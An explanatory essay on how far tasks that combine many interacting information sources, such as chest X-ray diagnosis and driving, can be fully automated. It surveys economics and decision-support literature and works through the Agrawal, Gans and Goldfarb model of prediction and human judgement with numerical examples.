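# Full automation and decision support in tasks that combine many sources of information

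## What full automation, partial automation and decision support mean

Automation means having a machine or program do work that a person would otherwise do. It can cover all or part of a task, so an organisation that adopts an algorithm must decide how much to hand over. This is hard to decide for tasks such as driving in traffic or diagnosing a patient, where a person has to interpret many pieces of information together because the meaning of one depends on the others. Some people think algorithms can never do such tasks alone. Others think they could but that it would cost too much, or that a person working with an algorithm does better than either alone.

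For example, a doctor might be reading the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough. The X-ray shows a pale patch low in the right lung, and the notes record the patient's age, symptoms, smoking and earlier illnesses. If the patient has had a high fever for three days, the patch is probably pneumonia and the doctor will prescribe antibiotics. If the patient has no fever, has smoked for forty years and is losing weight, the same patch may well be a tumour, and the doctor will order a more detailed scan.

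The doctor's work, from looking at the film and the notes to choosing what to do, is a task. In *Impacts of the Use of Machine Learning on Work Design*, Crowston and Bolici (2020) use a definition from the study of jobs, in which a task is work that turns inputs into outputs that matter to the goals of the job. Here the inputs are two information sources, the film and the notes. They are interacting sources, which means they can't be scored separately and
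 added up. If a scoring sheet for lung cancer did add them, as f(film) + g(notes), a fever would change the total by the same amount, g(fever) − g(no fever), whatever the film showed. But a fever ought to lower the suspicion of cancer a good deal when the film shows a patch, since an infection would explain the patch, and hardly at all when the film is clear.

Knowing a patient's history improved diagnostic performance in 15 of 22 studies reviewed by Kehn Yapp and colleagues at the University of Sydney, according to Radiology Business. Some radiologists worry that knowing the history will bias what they see on the film.

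A state is one complete way the relevant facts could be when the doctor has to decide, such as "pneumonia, no tumour, no heart failure" or "pneumonia with a tumour behind it". Prediction means using the available information to estimate which state holds, and in this sense it need not concern the future. Actions are the things the doctor can do next, such as prescribe, scan or wait. If the prediction is a 10 per cent chance of a tumour, somebody still has to work out how much worse a missed tumour is than a needless scan before the doctor can choose an action. In economic models of automation, judgement means working out how good or bad each action would be in a given state.

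The doctor may also know things that no algorithm was given. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes an emergency department where an algorithm predicts from health data what resources a patient will need. The staff can see that the patient does not speak the local language and will need more resources. Such contextual information is a common reason for keeping a person in the task, though a hospital could remove this particular advantage by adding a language field to the record.

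Full automation means that the system carries out the whole task, including choosing the action, and no person decides individual cases. Under partial automation, the system does part of the task or handles some of the cases, and people do the rest. Which label fits depends on how the task is defined. An algorithm that reports on X-rays unaided has fully automated the reporting, but reporting is only one part of diagnosing and treating patients. A job combines many tasks. For example, Crowston and Bolici cite the computer support specialist, for whom the US Department of Labor lists 16. A program that answered every user's question would leave the other 15, and might make one of them harder, because specialists often learn from users' questions that something has gone wrong with the system.

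### Degrees of automation

The standard way to describe levels of automation between none and full comes from engineering psychology. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Sheridan had helped devise a ten-step scale of automation in the 1970s. At the bottom of that scale, the person works unaided. Around the middle, the system proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves or, one step higher, unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At the top, the system acts without consulting anyone. The 2000 paper added the idea that each of the four functions has its own level of automation.

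A system can therefore be highly automated in one function and have little automation in another. In an X-ray department, a digital detector captures the image, but a person still has to ask the patient about symptoms, so acquisition is partly automated. Software may analyse the image and mark the patch. The doctor chooses the treatment, and a nurse gives it. At a help desk that runs on email, by contrast, software takes in the reports and sends out the replies, while a technician analyses each problem and decides how to respond. Card-fraud detection is highly automated in all four functions. Crowston and Bolici observe in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, an earlier version of their framework, that it has to be, because there are too many transactions, arriving too fast, for people to examine.

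Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that much of the early economics of automation treated a task as either automated or not, although computer scientists had long used a continuum.

Schrills and Franke argue that a scheme from 2000 still suits systems that learn from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote. They say AI extends the earlier research without invalidating it, and designers still have to decide which functions to automate and how far, and find out how this affects the people involved. The scheme is still useful for working out what the person does, but it fits less neatly where a single trained network turns camera images directly into steering commands, since such a network has no obvious point where analysis stops and choice begins.

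### Where decision support came from

The idea of building computers to help with part of a decision developed in management studies. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions, which he meant as two ends of a continuum. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is routine and the organisation has a definite procedure for it, and non-programmed to the extent that it is new, consequential or hard to define, so that people have to rely on general problem-solving ability. Simon also divided decision-making into three phases: intelligence (noticing that a decision is needed), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice.

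Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, combined the two ideas. They renamed Simon's poles "structured" and "unstructured" to make clear that the terms described the problem rather than the computer. In a fully structured problem, all three phases can be written as rules. Their example was reordering stock when demand, delivery times and costs are well known. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to buy, and the order goes out with no manager involved. A problem is semi-structured if no such rule can be written for one or two of the phases. For example, the problem may be hard to spot but the remedy easy to calculate. In that case, they would have a manager and a computer search for the problem together and leave the rest to the computer. They thought interactive computing had the most promise for semi-structured problems.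 Their working paper used the term "management decision systems", but the journal version later that year used "decision support systems", which became the usual name.

Decision support now has a fairly exact meaning. The system supplies information, a prediction or a recommendation, and a person decides.

Gorry and Scott Morton did not think that the line between structured and unstructured problems stayed put. Reordering stock had itself once been the work of well-paid middle managers, and by 1971 a formula did it better, on average, for standard items. They expected more decisions to cross the line as analysts drew out the models that managers carried in their heads and wrote them down. (They did not expect managers to run out of work, since for every problem solved there would be ten more.)

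Machine learning has also changed which tasks can be automated. Crowston and Bolici explain that a learning system works from a large set of past inputs and outputs, so nobody has to state the rule that connects them. This matters for tasks such as reading X-rays, where an experienced radiologist can recognise pneumonia without being able to write out a procedure for doing so. They say that some tasks remain difficult, mainly those with many exceptions and those where the right answer for a given input changes over time. Calling a task semi-structured therefore describes what people knew how to specify at the time, and is weak evidence about what machines will be able to do later.

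### Three forms of partial automation

The most familiar form is decision support, as defined above, where an algorithm only gives advice. A navigation app proposes a route, and the driver chooses whether to follow it. Radiology software marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray, and the doctor decides what it is. Because a person sees every case, they can catch the algorithm's mistakes, but they can also overrule it when it is right. Decision support saves less labour than one might expect, because someone still has to attend to each case.

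Case splitting assigns whole cases either to the algorithm alone or to a person. At an airport passport gate, the barrier opens for travellers whose faces match their passports, and an officer deals with the rest. Crowston and Bolici call this "blended decision making" and describe two ways of arranging it. The system may act on cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person, or a person may choose which cases to delegate to the system.

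Chest X-rays are an obvious candidate for automation. A rapid review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, puts the reported share of abnormal films at between 1 and 20 per cent, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal ones. It describes a form of triage in which AI separates normal from abnormal films without a radiologist's direct involvement. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the United Kingdom could work this way. If the algorithm wrongly sorts a film with a small tumour as normal, no radiologist will look at it, so safety depends on accurate sorting.

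In the remaining form, an automated system handles every case from the start and can call a person for help. A car-park barrier reads tickets and takes payment all day, and connects the driver to an attendant when it cannot read a ticket. This resembles case splitting, but the handover comes in the middle of a case, so the person has to work out quickly what has happened so far. This has long been a problem in aviation, where pilots can lose track of what the autopilot is doing and then be surprised by its next action or struggle to take over in a crisis. Crowston and Bolici expect opaque learning systems to make the problem worse.

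A system of this kind can come very close to full automation. Automation is full if people only set the system's limits, watch its overall performance and repair it, because no person is deciding individual cases. It is partial if people regularly tell the system what to do in a particular case. The operating domain (the places, conditions and kinds of case in which the system may work) also matters. For example, the usual levels of driving automation distinguish a car that drives itself within a limited domain from one that could do so anywhere. Full automation is easier to achieve in a narrower domain, but it is also less of an achievement.

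### Three claims and the evidence for each

Three claims against full automation are logically separate: that it is impossible, that it costs too much, and that it performs worse than a person and an algorithm together. People who favour keeping a person in the task often treat them as one. A fully automated X-ray service might be possible and cheap but still miss tumours that a doctor with the same software would find. Or it might outperform that doctor but cost more than any hospital would pay.

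The strongest claim is that full automation is impossible, and it is also the easiest to refute. One working system that does the whole task to an acceptable standard, without hidden human decisions, is enough to refute it for that task and operating domain. The lack of such a system proves much less, since engineers may not have built it yet. A mathematical argument could support the claim, but it would have to rule out approximate solutions as well as perfect ones. Anyone making the argument would also have to explain how doctors and drivers manage with the same interacting sources. They make mistakes too, so showing that a machine cannot avoid mistakes would not show that people are needed.

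The claim about cost needs different evidence: what each further gain in accuracy costs, what the remaining human work costs, how much damage errors do, and how many users share the expense of development. Li and colleagues build their model on the distinction between what is technically feasible and what is worth paying for. They conclude that a firm will often do best to stop at partial automation even where full automation is possible. A driverless car on a public road doesn't show that full automation is worth paying for, because its operator may be losing money on every trip. A calculation at today's prices will also go out of date as prices change.

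To test whether a person and an algorithm do better together than apart, an experiment has to measure the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together. Many experiments don't measure the algorithm alone. They can detect augmentation, where a person does better with the algorithm than without it, but not synergy, where the two together do better than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) drew this distinction in a review of earlier experiments and found that, on average, there was augmentation but no synergy.

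Newer experiments, which use generative AI, show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. A hospital that only compared doctors with and without software could therefore find that the software helped them but miss that it would have done better alone.

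These are averages over very different tasks, and the experiments that tested the AI alone may not be typical of the rest. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks, though the analysis cannot establish that the division was the cause. An average over hundreds of experiments is also not enough to predict the result for a particular task. For chest X-rays, the result may depend largely on whether the doctor has a patient history that the algorithm lacks, which is why one experiment with radiologists varied both the AI's help and the history the doctors could see.

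## The argument that combinations and uncertainty block full automation

The usual case for calling full automation impossible begins with the number of ways in which interacting sources can combine. As a list of premises, it runs:

1. In some tasks the right action depends on many interacting sources.
2. Each extra source multiplies the number of possible combinations.
3. An algorithm working alone needs a correct response to every combination it might meet.
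4. Nobody can write a rule for every combination, and records of past cases contain only a small share of them.
5. Even with all its sources in hand, the algorithm often cannot settle which state holds.
6. People can deal with combinations they have never met, and with uncertainty about the state.

The conclusion is that a person must decide at least some of the cases. The chest X-ray discussed earlier is an example of the first premise, and the second is arithmetic. Most of the dispute is about how an algorithm produces its responses and whether people have the ability that the last premise attributes to them.

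### Counting the combinations

Suppose a doctor's information consists of answers to yes/no questions, such as whether the patient has a fever, smokes or is losing weight. Ten such sources give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A specialist who wrote one rule a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would finish the rules for ten sources in just over two days and the rules for twenty in nearly nine years. Real sources usually have more than two possible values, and ten questions with five possible answers each give 9,765,625 combinations.

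Past cases cover only a small share of the possible combinations. A hospital's records of 100,000 patients could include at most a tenth of the combinations of twenty sources, and only if no two patients had the same combination. In practice, a few common combinations recur and most never appear.

The number of combinations exaggerates the work, because one rule can cover many of them. The rule "If the film shows a patch and the patient has lost weight and has no fever, order a detailed scan" uses only three sources, so it covers all 131,072 combinations of the other seventeen. Many other combinations cannot occur, or require the same action as similar combinations. A programmer therefore needs only enough rules to capture the distinctions that change the action, but experts often cannot say what those distinctions are.

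### Polanyi's point and the left turn

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described the difficulty in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." People ride bicycles without being able to explain how they stay upright, and even the best explanation won't keep a child from falling off a few times. Polanyi called knowledge that people use but cannot put into words "tacit".

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, built a theory of employment on this point. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, while driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque are nonroutine. They hypothesized that computers replace workers in routine tasks and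 make them more productive in nonroutine problem-solving and communication.

American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the hypothesis well. From the 1970s, workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks and more on nonroutine analysis and dealing with people, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest. This is good evidence about the computers of that period but little evidence about machines that learn, because neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) had played hardly any part in the changes, as Autor and colleagues pointed out. They also wrote that the need for explicit instructions seemed a binding constraint "at present".

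The best-known example is a driver turning left against oncoming traffic, from *The New Division of Labor*, a book that two of these economists published a year later (Levy and Murnane 2004). They wrote that so many factors bear on the turn that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would replicate what the driver does. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne 2013) quoted this sentence alongside Google's announcement, six years after the book came out, that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Cars with nobody at the wheel now make left turns in ordinary city traffic.

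*How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005) argues that a computer can take over a task only if someone can represent the information in a form the computer can use and express the processing as rules. Levy and Murnane counted as rules both a programmer's instructions and equations estimated from past cases, including neural networks. Their example was a truck driver making a turn, who draws on sights and sounds from the street and on the feel of the brake pedal and steering wheel. They thought this information was hard to represent and the processing could not be expressed as either kind of rule, at least for the time being. Their earlier book had said that computers would take over more human work as computer science advanced. Computers have since become able to make such turns, so the difficulty of imagining a set of rules was weak evidence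 that none existed.

### How learned models avoid the list

A learned model needs no separate entry for each combination. The simplest kind, an additive model, multiplies each source by a weight and adds the results to a starting value:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₀x₂₀

Each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. With twenty sources, the model has 21 numbers to estimate, and these give a score to all 1,048,576 combinations, including those nobody has seen. Levy and Murnane describe a similar commercial model. Statisticians at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, used past mortgages to estimate how much each of fourteen items on an application helped to predict default within four years. Software then used the resulting equation to calculate the probability of default for each new application.

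An additive model leaves out interactions, although additive formulas have often matched or beaten experts in records of past decisions. Including interactions takes fewer extra numbers than the count of combinations suggests. Suppose a cancer score adds 3 points for a patch on the film, subtracts 0.1 for a fever, and subtracts a further 2 when both occur. A fever then lowers the score by 2.1 if the film shows a patch and by only 0.1 if the film is clear, which is the pattern a doctor would want. This interaction adds one number to the model. Twenty sources form 190 pairs, so a model with every pairwise interaction has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 numbers.

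| Interactions in the model | Numbers to estimate for 20 yes/no sources |
|---|---|
| None (additive) | 21 |
| Pairs | 211 |
| Pairs and groups of three | 1,351 |
| Pairs and groups of three and four | 6,196 |
| Groups of every size | 1,048,576 |

A model that includes groups of every size has as many parameters as there are combinations, so it is the complete list in another form. Smaller models all assume that the task has a simpler structure.

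Neural networks assume structure too, but engineers do not have to specify in advance which interactions matter. A network that classifies photographs typically computes simple features such as edges, combines them into larger ones such as outlines, and uses the same features for every picture. This makes the number of possible pictures much less of an obstacle. Even a ten-by-ten grid of black and white dots can form more than 10³⁰ pictures, and no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them. Yet researchers at Stanford used 129,450 past cases to build a system that matched dermatologists' accuracy in judging from a picture whether a skin blemish was cancerous.

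### Susskind's criticism

Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, uses the skin-cancer system as one of his examples to argue that economists underestimated machines because they assumed that a machine must do a task the way a person does. In 2014, for example, Autor wrote that a programmer must first fully understand the steps of a task and then write a program that simulates them. When learning systems began to do nonroutine tasks, economists explained this by saying that the systems had inferred the tacit rules that people follow.

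Susskind thinks this explanation is wrong too, because the systems often follow rules unlike any that people use. Experts at the board game Go had long held that a player should not place a stone on the fifth line from the edge. DeepMind's program AlphaGo did so on move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and won the game. AlphaGo was trained on moves by human experts, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from three days of games against itself, so it had no record of human play from which to extract tacit rules.

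If a machine can find its own way of doing a task, it matters much less that people cannot explain how they do it. Polanyi may be entirely right about people, but his claim does not establish what machines can do. Susskind would ask whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that some routine exists that would let a machine perform it, instead of whether the task is routine for a person.

Susskind's criticism is sound, though some of the evidence for it is imperfect. He lists forecasts that failed soon after economists made them, but in these cases engineers automated only part of the work, or a narrower version of it. One paper named waiting at tables as hard to automate in the same year that two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets, but the tablets handled only ordering and paying. The driverless cars that appeared two years after the 2003 paper had a low level of autonomy,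 as Susskind acknowledges, and classifying a picture of a blemish is only one step in a diagnosis. Autor and colleagues had warned against supposing that a computer must reproduce everything a worker does. They noted that cash machines replaced much of the work of bank tellers without verifying signatures or making polite conversation. But their warning concerned which functions a machine has to perform, so it does not answer Susskind's complaint, which is about how the machine performs them.

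The term "routinisable" is also less useful for forecasting than it sounds. It explains why the earlier forecasts failed, but nobody can tell whether a task is routinisable by looking at how people do it, and often the only convincing test is to build a machine that does the task.

### When the structure is missing

Learned models do well when the patterns that matter are simple enough to show up in the available data, similar cases call for similar actions, and new cases resemble old ones, but none of these conditions is guaranteed.

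Models that consider only a few sources at a time fail most completely when the answer depends on an interaction among many sources at once. Suppose the right answer were "yes" exactly when an odd number of twenty sources read yes, with every combination equally likely. Knowing any nineteen of the sources would leave the answer at fifty-fifty, so a model limited to pairs or groups of three would do no better than chance. A programmer who knew the rule could still automate the task in one line of code. Interactions of this kind make a rule hard to find from examples without making the task impossible to automate.

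A person who had to learn that rule from examples would probably fail too. Doctors and drivers face as many combinations as an algorithm does, and they cannot have stored an answer to each one. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) recounts Simon's explanation of how people manage, which is that they often settle for an option that is good enough and adjust that standard as they find out what is attainable. People must also be relying on structure in the task, and a machine may be able to find that structure or some substitute for it. If the task has no such structure, people can't do it either.

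A defender of the argument can still reply that people may use structure that machines miss. This has been true at times. Levy and Murnane observed in 2004 that a four-year-old could cross a crowded room and choose an apple from a bowl, while nobody had managed to program a machine to do it. But such gaps can close, and they have to be shown for each task and each machine.

Rare cases are a more practical worry. If a dangerous combination of symptoms occurs in one in 100,000 patients, a training set of 200,000 will contain about two examples, far too few to estimate how the symptoms interact. A model that got every such case wrong could still be 99.999 per cent accurate overall, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do.

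A model that was accurate in testing can become inaccurate when conditions change. A new disease may produce the same patch on the film, or a city may redesign a junction. The mortgage model had a related weakness, because its statisticians had outcomes only for applications that lenders had approved. Levy and Murnane thought this made little difference in practice. But a lender who used the software to approve the kinds of borrowers that lenders had always rejected would have been relying on evidence about other kinds of borrowers.

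Designers can also simplify the task. Autor and colleagues cite Simon's observation that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology answered its general telephone number with speech software that asked callers for a first and last name. The software could match "Larry Brown" with a directory entry, but a rambling request for a physics professor called Smith would have been much harder. Callers it could not match went to a human operator. This case splitting works because the easy cases are common, but it doesn't show whether software could have handled the rest.

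### Chance, missing facts and unfamiliar situations

The premise about uncertainty covers three separate difficulties, and a person is a remedy for only some of them.

Some uncertainty is due to chance, which neither a person nor an algorithm can remove, so it is no reason to prefer either. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and nothing in the scene shows whether he is about to step out, a human driver and an automated one can both slow down, but neither can know what he will do. When the best possible forecast gives an outcome an 80 per cent chance, a person or an algorithm that predicts that outcome will be wrong in a fifth of such cases.

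Often, though, the missing facts exist but the system was not given them. Levy and Murnane describe a doctor interviewing a patient, who listens to the words but also considers the patient's history and notices when the patient avoids eye contact or breaks off a sentence halfway. In such cases a person can reduce the uncertainty because they already have the contextual information or know what to ask. This advantage lasts only while the system can't get the same information. A hospital can connect a microphone, and a program can question the patient itself. Some facts will be expensive to capture, and patients may not want a hospital to record others.

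Situations unlike any in the system's training are harder to assess. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, uses the term "generalization difficulty" for the additional uncertainty present in use but not in training. It arises when the patterns learned in training no longer hold. A new combination of information is not enough to cause it. With twenty sources, a great many patients will present a combination absent from the training data, but most of them will resemble earlier patients closely enough for a model to handle them.

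Levy and Murnane give the example of a new Ford Taurus with a power seat that does not work. The garage's diagnostic tool checks for faults that engineers foresaw, such as a bad switch, a broken wire or a failed motor. If the cause is an unforeseen interaction between new electronic components, the tool finds nothing wrong, and the technician has to try something else, perhaps by analogy with an earlier repair. People can sometimes reduce such uncertainty by experimenting and by drawing on knowledge from outside the task, though a false resemblance can also mislead them. The diagnostic tool ran on rules written at a factory, so its failure is weak evidence about a system that has learned from a much wider range of material. Regardless of whether people or algorithms handle unfamiliar cases better, there is a practical problem if an algorithm returns a confident answer to a case it has no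 basis for judging, because nobody knows that a person should take over.

### Recent restatements

Newer versions of the argument rarely rely on the number of combinations alone. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on how engineers come to trust software, applies Polanyi's point to language models and argues that a great deal of tacit knowledge does not exist in a form that training data can include. The author recalls needing alcohol fuel for a camping stove in Finland and taking a day and a half to discover that only petrol stations with staff sold it. Locals take this fact for granted and newcomers lack it, but it is easy to write down, as the paper itself shows. Knowledge that nobody can put into words is a stronger case, though even there a system may learn from recordings of what skilled people do. The paper's point is therefore about what the data contain at present.

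*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats that limit as movable. In its model, the boundary of automation depends on the technology for measuring work and verifying results, so better sensors or checks can make more tasks automatable. The paper criticises an earlier economic model for holding the boundary fixed. A movable boundary seems to describe missing information more accurately, and it implies that investment could remove much of the supposed impossibility.

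Zanardelli questions the assumption that adding a person makes automation safe when tasks are complex. In his computer simulation, a firm gives tasks of varying difficulty to a person, a machine or both together. The pair produced the most value on complex tasks only if each improved the other's work, and otherwise it could do worse than the person or the machine alone. Much of this result comes from how the simulation was set up. In one version, the pair's performance is the average of the two, which can never exceed the better of them, and the firm starts out earning a lower margin from the pair than from the machine, though the pair's margin can grow later. The simulation is not evidence about how real pairs perform, but it does show that difficulty and uncertainty alone are not enough reason to combine people and machines.

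In the most ambitious recent paper, Fourati and colleagues argue on three grounds that human participation may persist however capable AI becomes. People may have abilities or perspectives that the AI lacks. This ground is the closest to the argument from combinations, but Fourati and colleagues do not consider it decisive in the long term. They cite the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that such differences can improve joint performance, although the review found no synergy on average. People may also value taking part, or need to because they are accountable, as when a physician has to authorise a treatment. That is a reason not to automate fully even if full automation works.

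The paper's main reason is that in some activities nobody knows the aim at the start. For example, a user asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and realises they want a quiet neighbourhood café. The user's aim formed through the exchange, so a system working alone from the first request would have pursued the wrong one. The paper uses a small model to answer the objection that a good enough system could predict where the user would end up. In the model, the aim has two possible values and switches at random with a 5 per cent probability in each round. Even a system that knows these odds has at most a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.6 per cent, of predicting the whole sequence over 100 rounds.

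Predicting every step is a severe test, and few users would care about it. Predicting only the final aim is easier, but in this model the chance of success after 100 rounds is still barely above one half, so the conclusion still holds. However, it supports a narrower claim than the title suggests. The randomness is in what the user wants, which the user could not have predicted either, so the system has to keep asking. A patient's choice between two treatments might depend on a conversation, but whether a patch on an X-ray is a tumour does not. Fourati and colleagues accept that tasks with a settled aim, such as transcribing speech, can run largely without people. Many cases in driving and diagnosis also have an aim settled enough for that.

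### What the argument proves

The argument is conclusive against a system with a separate hand-written rule for each combination. It is also strong against hand-written rules in general when experts cannot state the distinctions they rely on and nobody can simplify the setting.

The argument does not rule out full automation by learned systems, because their errors need only be rare and mild enough for the task; they do not need a correct response to every combination. It does identify where those errors are likely to occur, which is useful for deciding how to test a system or where to limit its operating domain. To prove full automation impossible, the argument would have to show that a task has enough structure for people to do it acceptably but none that any learning system could exploit, even approximately. None of the versions discussed here shows this.

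The argument proves very little about people, since it assumes they have the ability it needs to demonstrate. A person who knows a fact that the system lacks has a real advantage. An organisation can often remove that advantage by collecting more data, which can also reduce errors on rare cases, but each improvement takes resources and may not be worth them.

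## An economic model of prediction and human judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) presents an economic model that distinguishes prediction, which identifies the state of the world, from judgement, which determines what each action is worth in that state. More data can help an algorithm predict the state, but somebody still has to supply the judgement. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction and examine what happens to the value of judgement.

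Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The bank will approve a payment it knows is legitimate and refuse one it knows is fraudulent. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs £90 and refusing a legitimate one costs £10, because the annoyed customer may start using another card. If p is the probability of fraud, approving loses 90p on average and refusing loses 10(1 − p), so the bank should refuse when p is above 10/(10 + 90), or 10 per cent. If refusing a legitimate payment costs £30 instead, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 15 per cent chance of fraud if the cost is £10 but approve it if the cost is £30, and a better fraud detector would not help it work out which cost is right.

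### A safe action and a risky one

The formal model has a safe action, which yields a payoff of S in every state, and a risky action, which yields either R or r, where R > S > r. For example, a doctor might choose between monitoring a patient (safe) and operating (risky), where the state is the patient's condition. At the start, the doctor does not know whether operating yields R or r in any given condition, and v is the probability that it yields R.

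Let R = 10, r = 0, S = 6 and v = 0.4. Operating without further thought yields 4 on average, so the doctor will monitor and get 6. Prediction alone does not change this, because it reveals the patient's condition but not whether operating is a good idea in that condition, which takes judgement. A doctor who has both will operate in the 40 per cent of cases where operating yields 10 and monitor in the rest, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6.

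Judgement is costly because it takes time. In each period, a person thinking about a state has a probability λ of working out the payoff, and each period of delay multiplies whatever they eventually get by a discount factor δ. Adding up the chances of succeeding now, next period and so on gives

λ̂ = λ / [1 − (1 − λ)δ]

which Agrawal and colleagues interpret as the quality of judgement. If the doctor has an even chance of success in each period, and each delay costs a ninth of the payoff, λ̂ is 0.9. This doctor always reaches the right answer in the end but loses a tenth of its value on the way, which leaves 0.9 × 7.6 = 6.84. If quality is below 6/7.6, or about 0.79, thinking costs more than it gains and the doctor should simply monitor.

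### When prediction and judgement are complements

Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. To see which applies to prediction and judgement, suppose a patient has one of two equally likely conditions. With a perfect prediction, the doctor only has to think about the condition the patient has. Without one, the doctor can either monitor the patient straight away or first think about both conditions.

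| Judgement quality | Best payoff without prediction | Payoff with prediction | Value of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 6.00 | 6.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 6.16 | 7.22 | 1.06 |
| 1.00 | 6.64 | 7.60 | 0.96 |

If the quality of judgement is below 0.79 in this example, judgement is too slow for anyone to use, and prediction is worthless. Between 0.79 and about 0.93, the two are complements. Improving judgement makes prediction more valuable, because a doctor without a prediction would not use judgement at all. Above about 0.93, a doctor without a prediction does best to consider one condition and then, if operating would be worthwhile for that condition, the other. The doctor operates only if it would be worthwhile for both, and so can manage fairly well without knowing which one the patient has. Further improvements in judgement then reduce the value of prediction,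 which makes the two substitutes. The chapter's conclusion describes them as generally complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult", which seems to refer to the lower limit of 0.79.

In the card example, unlike in the formal model, the bank already knows the better action in each state, so a perfect fraud detector would leave it almost nothing to judge. The doctor, however, does not know the better action even when the condition is certain. Better prediction therefore makes human judgement more valuable in some tasks and unnecessary in others, depending on whether the best action is obvious once the state is known.

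The subject of the judgement also matters. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) distinguishes between noticing hidden opportunities and noticing hidden costs. Without a prediction, people choose the safe action unless they notice a hidden opportunity. When a good prediction favours the risky action, they choose it unless they notice a hidden cost. Better prediction therefore raises the value of people who can spot hidden costs and lowers the value of those who can spot hidden opportunities.

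The evidence for complementarity is indirect. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) discusses a study of call-centre staff in which AI advice raised problems solved per hour by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novice and low-skilled workers. The three economists think these workers had differed mainly in how well they could predict the best reply, which the AI now did for them. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) cites an experiment at a university debating competition where an AI tool made weaker debaters clearer but improved the credibility and refutations of stronger ones. The stronger debaters may have gained because they had better judgement, but the experiment did not measure judgement separately.

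### Three groups of states

Real tasks have many more than two states. The extended model has n states, and the machine can identify the first m exactly. It can detect when one of the remaining states holds, but not which one. Agrawal and colleagues then speculate about how an organisation might divide the work if it listed the states from most to least frequent.

The k most frequent states come up so often that the organisation already knows the best action and can program it. The machine can identify the less common states, k + 1 to m, but nobody has worked out the best action in advance, so a person does so when one arises. In the remaining states, nobody knows which state holds, so judgement is not worth the time and the machine takes the safe action as a programmed default.

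If μᵢ is the probability of state i, the expected payoff is

V = (μ₁ + … + μₖ)G + λ̂(μₖ₊₁ + … + μₘ)G + (μₘ₊₁ + … + μₙ)S, where G = vR + (1 − v)S

With the same payoffs as before, G is 7.6. Suppose the three groups have total probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and judgement quality is 0.9. The table shows what each group contributes under three ways of handling the middle group.

| Group of states | Probability | Person judges the middle group | Default in the middle group | Judgement encoded in the machine |
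|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.7 | 5.320 | 5.320 | 5.320 |
| Intermediate | 0.2 | 1.368 | 1.200 | 1.520 |
| Indistinguishable | 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Total | 1.0 | 7.288 | 7.120 | 7.440 |

At these values, the person is worth having, but only by a small margin of 0.84 over the default in each intermediate case. The model includes losses from delay but leaves out wages, so a person whose wages exceeded 0.84 per case would not be worth employing. Once the organisation has encoded the person's knowledge, the machine decides every case without delay and the total rises to 7.44.

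In this model, case splitting is best as long as some states are identifiable but nobody has worked out what to do in them. Progress in AI can change which states are identifiable or which have a worked-out response. If the machine learned to identify half of the indistinguishable states, the share of cases needing a person would rise from 20 to 25 per cent and the total would rise by 0.042. But Agrawal and colleagues point out that the organisation can study these extra human decisions and may then be able to program them.

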